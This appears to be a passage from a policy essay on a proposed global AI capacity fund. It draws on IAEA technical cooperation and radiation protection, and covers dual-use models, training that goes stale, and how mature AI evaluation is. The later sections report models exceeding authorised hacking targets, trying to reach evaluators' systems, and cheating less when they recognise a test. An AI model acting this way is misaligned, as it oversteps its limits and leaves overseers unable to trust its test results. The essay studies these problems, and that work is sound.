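He is right about general-purpose models, but a fund could also pay for narrower systems. A model that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis takes an image and returns the estimated probability that the patient has the disease. Nobody can use it to write a computer virus, because it can't produce text. Someone could retrain the underlying network to recognise vehicles in drone footage, but free software for that already exists, so the donated model would save them very little work.

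A narrow or medical model can still be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported an experiment with their drug-discovery model, which normally penalised toxic molecules. When they changed the scoring to reward toxicity, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Making such a substance would still take a laboratory and controlled ingredients, but changing the scoring was enough to turn a tool for designing drugs into one for designing weapons.

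Speech recognition raises a different problem because a system can serve very different purposes while working as its designers intended. One that transcribes Hausa could let farmers who can't read use a telephone advice line, and could also let the security services search thousands of recorded calls.

| Application | What the system produces | How well the peaceful use separates |
|---|---|---|
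| Reading chest X-rays | A probability of disease | Very well |
| Identifying crop disease from photographs | The name of a disease | Very well |
| Forecasting floods | A map of expected water levels | Well, though armies use forecasts too |
| Transcribing a local language | Text of what people said | Poorly where police can tap telephones without a warrant |
| Designing drugs | Descriptions of new molecules | Poorly |
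| Farming advice from a general-purpose model | Text on almost any subject | Well for farmers who can only telephone it, poorly for whoever runs the server |
| Repairing government software with an AI agent | Changes to working code | Poorly, because repair and attack need the same skills |

The sixth row describes the kind of project a fund would probably receive most often. The ministry can restrict the telephone service to questions about farming, so the callers pose little risk, but its own staff can still use the model for anything. The fund could ask to see records of questions to the model, but those records would include farmers' private questions, and the staff who run the server could delete any they didn't want the fund to see.

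It also matters how much the aid adds to what a country could already do. If the ministry could have downloaded Kimi anyway, a fund that installs it for cassava advice has hardly increased the risk of a cyberattack. The IAEA used similar reasoning when it exempted published information from safeguards. A donated cluster of powerful chips adds more, and so does access to a closed model that its developer considers too good at hacking for general release. A fund could reasonably supply X-ray software to almost any government while examining requests for powerful chips or restricted models much more carefully.

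### What recipients could give up

Most states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as the Gambia, could not have built the nuclear weapons they renounced. The treaty was valuable to the nuclear powers because it also applied to countries with the skills to build them. Miller names Sweden, Switzerland, Romania and Yugoslavia among the states that had nuclear power programmes and at some point seriously considered a bomb without taking major steps towards one.

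With AI, the countries best able to build dangerous frontier models are the United States and China, which would be donors if they took part at all. One of the poorest countries would give up nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, and the United States and China would gain nothing from the promise.

Richer countries with plenty of electricity have more to offer, because a developer might want to build a very large data centre there. They could promise to track the chips or to refuse unregulated training projects. But in return they would want advanced chips rather than a course for hospital engineers, and they would have little interest in a fund designed for countries without reliable power.

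Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five international security arrangements for lessons about AI. They found that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both help members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry to encourage states to take part. They suggest that AI agreements could do the same by sharing safe applications. This could work once there is an agreement that donors want poorer countries to join, but until then donors would have no participation to reward.

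A recipient could make a smaller promise about the aid itself, like the peaceful-use promise that recipients make to the IAEA. A ministry could agree not to use donated systems to attack foreign networks or monitor political opponents. Such a promise would give the fund clear grounds to stop payments if it discovered misuse, but would do little to help it discover that misuse.

### What donors would gain instead

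Some of the benefits to donors are commercial. A ministry that builds its services around one company's model has to retrain staff and rewrite software before it can switch to another, so a few million dollars of credits may lead to many years of sales. Donors would also hope for goodwill, though voters in a recipient country may not know or care who paid for their hospital's software.

Better security is a more interesting benefit, because it doesn't require the recipient to favour the donor. Criminals routinely break into poorly protected computers in one country and use them to attack another, which makes the criminals harder to trace. AI agents can take over such computers too. If a fund pays a health ministry to update old software and hire someone to watch for intrusions, it removes a possible base for attacks on hospitals in Germany or Japan. The ministry also wants its computers to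 be secure, to protect its own patients.

This shared interest could partly replace the nuclear bargain, but it is much less concentrated. The existing nuclear powers gained a great deal from preventing one more country from getting the bomb, while securing one more ministry's computers removes one weak point among millions, including many inside the donor countries. A German finance minister could fairly ask why the money shouldn't go to securing German hospitals first.

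Influence over technical standards gives donors another reason to fund AI capacity. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes technical standards for industry, gives each full member one vote. A regulator trained in the donor's method of testing AI will understand it better than the alternatives and may well support it in a vote. If that method becomes the standard, the donor's companies have less to change when they sell abroad. The risk for the recipient is that its new experts know only the rules that suit the donor.

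### Washington and Beijing

The United States pays a quarter of the Technical Cooperation Fund, so its attitude would matter a great deal to any AI fund that copied the arrangement. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that countries could discuss AI but that these talks must not become a way of governing it worldwide, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He had said much the same to the Council a year earlier, in a speech that the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* approvingly summarised as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy.

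The US government wants other countries to use American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of chips, models and applications. This fits Kratsios' offer to share the benefits with allies and partners, because Washington can choose the buyers and set the terms. A common fund would take away both choices. The United States might still finance AI capacity in poorer countries, but probably through its own agreements and with more attention to who gets the chips than to whether a hospital has tested its software.

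According to the Center on International Cooperation, China took the opposite position at the Council. It has argued for years that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that keep others from the technology. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building.

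China has also created a channel outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed such a body at a conference in Shanghai. Chinese officials said at the time of the proposal that it would help developing countries build capacity and would bring national rules and technical standards closer together. Those are two of the gains any donor might want, and Chinese companies' open-weight models give Beijing something to offer that costs almost nothing to copy.

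China's 2023 initiative also supports testing AI systems according to their risk, but it doesn't make help for developing countries depend on passing those tests. Neither power has proposed an arrangement like the IAEA's, in which countries that receive equipment must also apply safety standards.

### Was nuclear aid any less of a contest?

Rivalry between donors is an old problem. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann studied why states gave civilian nuclear help, using his collection of agreements. He found that they mostly wanted to strengthen their allies, befriend their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, support other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern for non-proliferation explained their choices.

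In *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann adds access to oil as a motive. His cases include American help to Iran under the Shah, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. Lantis studied the more recent surge in nuclear cooperation agreements and found that competition for market share shaped suppliers' offers at least as much as strategy did.

Donors' selfish motives are not a good reason to reject an AI fund. Donors to nuclear programmes had them too, and hospitals still got radiotherapy units. But most of the rivalry took place in bilateral agreements, while the IAEA ran a separate programme open to all its members. The head of that programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. A Global Fund for AI could offer the same neutrality to governments that don't want to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, which may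 be the best political argument for creating one.

The Cold War rivals also agreed that no more countries should have the bomb, and they kept their competition for friends within that limit. Miller notes that the Soviet Union used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients' nuclear programmes, much as the United States did.

The closest AI equivalent to a shared limit is a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists among the developments of September 2026. It gives the two governments a way to handle accidents but doesn't govern what either supplies to other countries. If one government asks a ministry to test its software and the other doesn't, the second offer is easier to accept.

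Nuclear exporters had this problem too, and some of the research that Miller cites describes a "race to the bottom" in their standards. In 1978 the United States began refusing nuclear exports to countries that didn't accept safeguards on all their facilities. Other suppliers could still sell without that condition until the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted it in 1992, so a buyer who disliked the American terms could look for a reactor elsewhere.

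## Does training stay useful when AI models are replaced every few months?

Some training stays useful. An official who learns statistics or how to write a purchase contract can use those skills throughout her career, but what she learns about one AI model may be out of date before she gets home. Nuclear training rarely has this problem because hospitals and power stations keep the same kind of equipment for years. An AI fund that copied the IAEA's timetable would often teach people to test models no longer in use.

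### How slowly nuclear technology changes

A project that a government proposed by the May 2026 deadline starts 19 months later, on 1 January 2028, and its cycle ends 43 months after the deadline. According to the IAEA's *The TC programme cycle*, a project can last up to four years, so some could run until the end of 2031.

Review takes up much of the wait. In the previous cycle, governments sent in their notes by May 2024 and draft designs by August. The IAEA planned to finish its first technical review in January 2025, hold two rounds of comments in February and April, and have the Board decide in November. A radiotherapy project loses little by waiting, because the machine it needs will still be on sale.

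Nuclear equipment lasts much longer than the paperwork takes. American power reactors get an initial 40-year licence, which many operators have extended to 60 years. A hospital can expect to use a linear accelerator for ten years or more. A cobalt source weakens faster, but a physicist can calculate the loss before anyone orders the source. Its strength halves every 5.27 years, so it loses about 38% in 43 months.

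Safety standards change slowly too. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of scientists, adopted general recommendations in 1990, and the IAEA published standards based on them in 1996. The Commission's next set came out in 2007, and the final IAEA standards followed in 2014. These delays of six and seven years did little harm to training, because the main dose limit for workers stayed at an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years. The figure a technician learned in 1996 is still correct today. The IAEA can also move faster, as it did when the Commission sharply cut its recommended limit for the lens of the eye in April 2011. The IAEA put the new limit into an interim standard that same year.

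The programme also excludes most fast-changing technology, because the IAEA considers only projects that use "well-developed, mature" nuclear techniques. An AI fund with the same rule could probably pay for an AI chest X-ray system that hospitals had used for several years, but not for the latest general-purpose model.

### How quickly AI models outgrow their tests

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6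 Astra* reported 97.6%.

The early and late scores come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 problems and removed seven. The revision can't explain most of the rise, because 31 of the 43 remaining problems stayed the same. But it shows how much upkeep a test needs, even one that expert mathematicians wrote and checked.

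The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on tasks closer to ordinary work. The agents attempt real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement, and human judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Four months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

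Better software around the models accounts for part of that increase. In the July tests, for example, a second agent criticised each piece of work and the first agent revised it. High scores also don't mean that a model can do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The products change even faster than the scores. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). TechSpot reported that Anthropic had replaced it with Fable 5.1 by early September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. At two replacements every five months, a ministry that chose Fable 5 for a project in the IAEA's next cycle would see seven newer versions before the work began and about 17 before it ended.

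### A test suite ordered in May 2026

Suppose a ministry had asked in May 2026 for a set of tests on which the best model scored 2.5%, as on the Remote Labor Index at its launch. A percentage can't keep rising in a straight line, so it is easier to project the odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. On the index, the best agent's odds improved about 27-fold in 13 months, from 1 to 39 to roughly 1 to 1.4. If the ministry's tests followed the same path, the odds after t months would be

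odds = (1/39) × 27^(t/13)

The best model would pass about 76% of the tests when the project opened, after 19 months, 95% seven months later, and nearly all of them by the end of the cycle. On a test where scores rose as they have on FrontierMath Tier 4, the best model would pass nearly everything before the first course. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because progress could slow and the last few tasks may be the hardest. But progress would have to slow a great deal for the tests to stay difficult until December 2029.

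A test can still be useful when every model scores highly on it. If every model on the market reads a health ministry's X-rays correctly, the ministry can buy the cheapest one. Such a test checks whether a system is good enough for a fixed job, and it stays useful as long as the job stays the same and the images don't leak into training data. But a test that regulators use to check whether the newest models can break into computers has to be updated as those models improve.

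The tasks AI systems perform also change. A ministry might buy a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and find that the next version can send orders to a pharmacy as well. Tests designed to catch wrong answers would not detect mistakes in those orders.

The ministry's list would also lack tests that nobody had thought of yet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after the IAEA's deadline. OpenAI then wrote a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond its authorized target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. A regulator who learned about Sol's result in August would have expected the wrong behavior from Astra in September.

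### Which skills last

The tools for marking tests can go out of date as quickly as the questions. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human decisions on four older models. When it tried the judge on two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while humans accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge was still of some use because it put the models in nearly the right order, but its pass rates for both new models were more than twice the human ones. A regulator who knew how to check a sample against human decisions would have noticed the error instead of overestimating the models.

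The method for writing a test can also outlast the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test that uses old software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that models had already been exposed to those flaws. It built a new version using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39%. A team that knows how to collect recent flaws and turn them into test cases can build another version next year.

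The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates:

| What the aid provides | What makes it out of date | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one model's habits and weak points | The next version | A few months |
| Settings for an automated judge | Models unlike the ones used to adjust it | A few months |
| A fixed set of very hard questions | Leaks and rising scores | One or two years |
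| Skill with particular testing software | New software and new kinds of model | Two or three years |
| Private local X-rays with confirmed diagnoses | New scanners, or a change in the job | Five years or more |
| Rules for procurement and incident reporting | Products that the rules don't cover | Five to ten years |
| Legal authority to inspect or stop a system | A new law, or a gap in the old one | Decades |
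| Statistics and experimental design | Very little | A whole career |

Training in statistics stays useful because the methods don't depend on how a model works. If a system misses 10 of 200 confirmed tuberculosis cases, the measured miss rate is 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The calculation is the same for a model from 2026 or 2029, or for a human radiologist. Experimental design is equally general. An official who has learned to keep test images secret, and to include patients from rural clinics as well as the capital's main hospital, can do both when testing any product.

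How long a rule lasts depends on how officials write it. A procurement rule that approves Fable 5 by name would have needed changing twice in 2026, while one that makes a hospital repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model would not have needed changing at all. Similarly, staff can use the same incident form for chatbots and other AI systems if they use it to record which version was running, what it did, who noticed and whether anyone was harmed.

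### Do institutions outlast their tools?

A good regulator remains useful after the machines it inspects are replaced. When a hospital replaces its cobalt unit with a linear accelerator, the same office can license the new machine under the same law, and many of the same people can inspect it after some extra training. The IAEA's *Management of Technical Cooperation for Development* describes 15 years of help to Belarus that ended when the second unit of its nuclear power station began operating in 2023. The Agency advised the operator on its management system and the regulator on supervising the plant's safety. Both organisations will need those skills for as long as the station runs.

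AI assistance can also build institutions. The United Nations cites a German course for officials whose topics include assessing the effects of algorithms and writing guidelines for buying AI systems. These skills are among the longer-lasting ones. The UN also says that more than 87% of graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months, but it doesn't explain how it credits a national strategy to one graduate. A strategy is also weak evidence that anyone in the government can test a model.

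The case for investing in institutions is good for law and administration but weaker for technical skill. A radiation regulator that gets no new training for five years can still measure a dose, as long as someone calibrates its instruments. An AI regulator in the same position might approve a dangerous system because it passed an old test. That could be worse than having no regulator if a hospital relied on the approval and stopped checking the system for faults. The regulator remains useful only if its staff can practise on current models and enough of them stay when companies offer better pay.

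A ministry can replace its AI model less often by keeping one open-weight model on its own server. If the model does a narrow job well, such as finding tuberculosis on X-rays, staff might use the same training for five years. But criminals will attack the ministry with newer models, so its security staff would still need regular training.

### Paying for updates

The United Nations acknowledges that AI skills need constant updating and "will require ongoing investment". Yet the Global Fund for AI would be temporary. A country that reached tier 1 in the planned two to four years would still have to pay for a testing team every year afterwards.

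According to the proposal, countries that advance would qualify more easily for development finance, but borrowing to pay salaries is risky for a poor government. Bonds would fit these costs badly because they bring spending forward. That makes sense for a data centre, but updates have to continue for as long as anyone uses AI. The proposal's example is vaccine bonds, which are backed by donor pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, far longer than an AI chip stays competitive.

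The IAEA also expects governments to maintain their staff and infrastructure after a project ends. But it prepares each two-year programme while the previous one is running, so a government whose regulator needs more training can apply again.

A standing update budget would give AI recipients something similar. If the fund raised $3 billion and set aside 20%, it would have $600 million, or $60 million a year for ten years. Divided among 60 countries, that is $1 million each per year, which could probably pay for a small team, its computing, new test cases and a few placements abroad. The fund would then have less to spend on computers and courses at the start. Donors would also have to accept leaving much of their money unspent for years, which is hard to defend when hospitals need it now.

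It makes more sense to fund people for five years or longer, and let them choose new tests and software every few months, than to give six-month grants. Shorter grants would let the fund change what it pays for without a reserve, and it could have paid for tests based on the Hugging Face incident by early 2027. But few engineers would leave a secure job for a six-month contract, and a small ministry could spend much of its time writing applications. With longer grants, the fund could keep a separate sum to respond to emergencies, much as the IAEA did when it bought equipment for Syria and Türkiye after the earthquake of February 2023.

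Grants that pay for results can reward a ministry for an AI developer's work. If a fund had promised money in October 2025 to any ministry whose AI system could complete 40% of the Remote Labor Index, the target would have seemed hard. By November 2026, a ministry could have met it by buying a subscription to Anthropic's Fable 5.2. It would be better to pay for the work of the ministry's own staff, measured for example by how soon they retest a system after an update or how many reported faults they investigate.

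Annual progress reports like the IAEA's would also be too slow for approving new tests. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a supplier would release about five model versions between reports, so an AI testing team would need permission to change its tests without waiting for the fund's approval.

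## Is AI evaluation mature enough to be taught like radiation protection?

Some AI evaluation is mature enough to be taught like radiation protection. A course can already teach a regulator to check whether an AI system detects tuberculosis on X-rays, or whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Hausa, but it can't yet teach her to certify that a general-purpose model is safe. Evaluators have no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is, two competent teams can get very different scores from the same model, and at least one recent model cheated less when its instructions mentioned a test.

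The IAEA avoids this difficulty by supporting only mature nuclear techniques. Radiation protection easily qualifies, because a new regulator in a poor country can rely on a measuring system that others spent a century building.

### What a radiation regulator inherits

The system starts with a unit. Physicists first measure the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, in grays (one gray is one joule per kilogram). Some kinds of radiation do more damage per joule, so the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) gives each kind a weight: 1 for X-rays and gamma rays, 20 for the alpha particles that some radioactive dusts emit. It gives each organ a weight too, according to how much harm a dose there is likely to cause. Multiplying and adding gives the effective dose in sieverts:

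effective dose = sum over organs of (organ weight × radiation weight × absorbed dose)

Suppose a worker inhales dust that gives her lungs 10 milligrays of alpha radiation. Alpha radiation has a weight of 20 and the lungs have a weight of 0.12, so her effective dose is 0.12 × 20 × 10 = 24 millisieverts. A colleague who stood near a cobalt source might also receive 24 millisieverts, spread over his whole body. The two accidents are physically very different, but the regulator can compare them and apply one limit to both. A sister body, the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements, defines the physical quantities. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, where governments agree on the metric system, named the sievert in 1979.

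A unit is of little use if instruments measure it differently. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, compares national laboratories' most accurate radiation standards. Most countries have no such standard, so in 1976 the IAEA and the World Health Organization set up a network of secondary laboratories. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, in Austria, calibrates reference instruments for network members, which then calibrate the dosimeters that hospitals and inspectors use. A clinic's reading is traceable if records link its dosimeter to one of the top laboratories.

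The IAEA also checks hospitals' radiation doses by post, so it doesn't have to rely on their own measurements. It sends a hospital small dosimeters, the staff irradiate them with a dose they have calculated, and the IAEA's laboratory measures the dose the dosimeters received. If the two figures differ by more than 5%, the IAEA helps the hospital find out why.

The evidence on radiation's health effects comes mainly from people whose doses scientists could estimate. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which Japan and the United States fund, runs a study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors that has followed about 120,000 people since 1950. A newer study, INWORKS, covers about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. UNSCEAR, a UN scientific committee on radiation, reviews this research for governments.

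The ICRP recommends limits based on that evidence, the IAEA writes them into its safety standards, and national governments make them law. Workers may receive an average of no more than 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year. The limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year from regulated sources, in addition to the two or three they receive from nature.

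### Ten hours at one metre

A trainee with a unit and a limit can answer practical questions in her first week. If a dosimeter reads 2 millisieverts an hour one metre from a source, a worker standing there would reach the average annual limit of 20 millisieverts in 10 hours.

Radiation from a small source spreads out as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. At two metres the rate is a quarter as high, 0.5 millisieverts an hour, and the worker could stay for 40 hours. In general, at a distance of d metres,

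hours to reach the limit = 20 ÷ (2 ÷ d²) = 10 × d²

At ten centimetres the answer is six minutes, which is why technicians handle sources with long tongs. A lead screen about 12 millimetres thick would halve the gamma rays from cobalt-60, turning the 40 hours into 80.

The formula assumes that the source is small and that nothing nearby scatters much radiation back. An inspector can check both assumptions by taking another reading. IAEA standards also require employers to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, not just below the limit, so a hospital that planned to expose its staff for nine hours a year would have to justify that plan.

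### The dispute over low doses

Some of the science behind radiation protection is unsettled. The dose limits rest on the linear no-threshold model, under which any dose adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. The ICRP puts the added risk for working-age adults at about 4.1% per sievert, adjusted for the severity of the cancers, so 20 millisieverts would add roughly one chance in 1,200.

Scientists broadly agree about doses above 100 millisieverts or so. Below that, the extra cancers are hard to find among the ordinary ones. Suppose 40% of people would get cancer anyway, and radiation adds 5.5% per sievert, the ICRP's figure for people of all ages. If N people each receive a dose of D sieverts, the model predicts 0.055 × N × D extra cancers, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 0.49 × √N. For the extra cancers to be twice as large as that chance variation, researchers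 need

N ≈ 320 ÷ D²

In theory, a study needs 320 people at a dose of one sievert, 32,000 at 100 millisieverts and 3.2 million at 10 millisieverts. Real studies need more, because the people they compare also differ in how much they smoke.

In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine argued that cells repair damage better at low doses, so the straight-line model exaggerates the risk. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed much the same evidence a year later and kept the model. INWORKS has since strengthened the case for it. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues reported that the workers' rate of death from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray, and the link remained when they looked only at workers who had received less than 100 milligrays. Critics reply that the study had no smoking records for most workers. The argument has also become political. In May 2025 President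 Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the model.

Supporters and critics of the straight-line model use the same dosimeters but disagree about how much cancer a given dose will cause. A regulator can do her job without resolving that disagreement. If the dose limit changes, she repeats the division above with the new limit.

### The same links in AI evaluation

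| What a regulator needs | Radiation protection | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A common unit | The sievert | None for harm; some tests express ability as the time a person would need |
| Instruments that agree | Dosimeters traceable to reference laboratories | Shared testing software, but scores depend on the setup |
| Evidence linking exposure to harm | Survivors and workers, followed for decades | Incident databases and a few studies of particular uses |
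| Agreed limits | 20 millisieverts a year for workers, 1 for the public | Thresholds that each developer sets for itself |

Human working time is the closest AI evaluation has to a unit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

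Those minutes measure ability, though, while regulators care about harm. They also don't convert from one subject to another. A model that can handle 40-minute mathematics tasks may handle hour-long programming tasks but only five-minute bookkeeping tasks. The sievert can combine doses of alpha particles and gamma rays because decades of biological research established how to weight each by the harm it does. Nobody has comparable weights for combining the harm from a misread X-ray with the harm from a stolen password, and it isn't clear that such weights would be desirable.

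Evidence of harm from AI is thin because few people record exposure to it. INWORKS was possible because employers had been recording workers' radiation doses since the 1940s. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, but nobody can calculate an incident rate from them without a count of uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, points out that developers have no common standard for analysing how people use their models while protecting privacy. Developers of open-weight models may not see that use at all.

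The panel notes that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds. But the developers define those thresholds, and no outside body verifies them against a standard test. A radiation regulator would not let a hospital choose its own dose limit and check its own compliance.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by acting in them. It scores the system on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one.

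The difference lies in the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model. It determines which tools the model can use and what the model remembers between requests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses used here. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long sessions so that the model can build on previous work.

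Both scores are valid. The standard setup allows a fair comparison because it treats every developer's model alike, while the adapted setup is closer to what customers get. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public problems rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and its coding product. The lower figure would have badly misled a regulator who wanted to know what the public could do with Sol.

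A radiation reading also depends on the setup, since moving the dosimeter from one metre to two cuts it by three-quarters. But a physicist can convert one reading into the other. No formula converts a score on one harness into a score on another:

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public problems) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 1.6 |

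The ratio declined partly because no score can exceed 100%, but knowing the gap for Sol still would not have let anyone predict the gap for Astra. Finding Astra's gap would have required running both tests, at $26,000 for the standard one and $19,000 for the other. That is a lot for a small ministry to spend on testing one model on one benchmark.

An evaluation score measures a model together with its harness, the software and tools it runs with. If a hospital uses a chatbot that can search patient records, the regulator needs to test that chatbot with its search tool connected. The developer's published score for the model alone doesn't measure how often the chatbot opens the wrong patient's file.

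### When the model recognises the test

A cobalt source emits the same gamma rays whether or not anyone is measuring them, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, can make the test results unrepresentative.

In 96% of cases in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning, 凤凰网科技 reports. However, written reasoning isn't a reliable sign of whether a model has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

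The 96% figure doesn't show that considering the possibility of a test changed how Mythos 5.2 behaved, since a model can raise that possibility and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic has looked for more direct evidence of an effect by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

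A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change the result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated the task with one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it, so an evaluator who ran only the second version would have understated the cheating by a factor of almost five. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took the shortcut 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covers one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

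Simple algebra shows how bad the problem could get. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its failure rate when it recognises a test, and b its failure rate when it doesn't. The evaluator observes

f = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If the model never fails when it recognises a test, then a is zero and b = f ÷ (1 − r). With r at 0.96, an observed failure rate of 1% would mean a rate of 25% in ordinary use. This is a worst case, and it overstates what AISI found, because a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily recognised the test, and it may consider the possibility just as often in ordinary use. Evaluators don't know a or b for most models, so they can't correct the result as a laboratory corrects a dosimeter that reads 3% low.

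Models also exploit faults in the tests. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because its staff had set it up wrongly. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its capability tests, but the monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats the detected rates as lower bounds.

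AI evaluation may get harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Evaluators have less to read when a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down.

### What the UN's scientists found

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions that should provide independent assessments "embryonic". Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts see mostly the data that companies choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent testing is standard.

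The panel also complains of leaked answers and benchmarks that have become too easy. It finds AI agents especially hard to test because they work for long periods and use outside tools, and because several agents together can fail in ways that none would alone. The panel sees promise in tests that run in realistic, changing environments, in methods for examining a model's internals, and in monitoring after release. However, the realistic tests are expensive, and examining a model's internals requires access that companies seldom give to outsiders.

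Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, including, according to the panel, many advanced economies. This makes training harder to arrange than in radiotherapy, where thousands of hospitals can take a visiting physicist. Few organisations can train a visiting AI evaluator, and richer governments want those places too. In May 2026, for instance, AISI agreed to share best practice and research findings with its Australian counterpart.

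Poorer countries have the most to add on language. More than 7,000 languages are in use, and AI development and testing cover only a small fraction of them. According to the panel, models are more likely to produce unsafe output in low-resourced languages, which have little text for machines to learn from, than in English. Protections may also miss local forms of misuse. The panel's example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. An evaluator in London might never think to test for it.

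The panel returned to the subject in a November brief on AI capacity. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, reports substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and safeguards that are easier to bypass in some of them. The brief recommends that countries build test sets with native speakers. It also advises governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services, according to Boechat (2026) in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems Suiting*. Rich countries are hardly a model here. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that only 39% of member countries require a risk assessment before a public body deploys AI.

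These briefs deserve a little less weight than the July report, because they go through less scientific scrutiny, as CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out. The two documents agree on languages.

### Was radiation protection any better in 1957?

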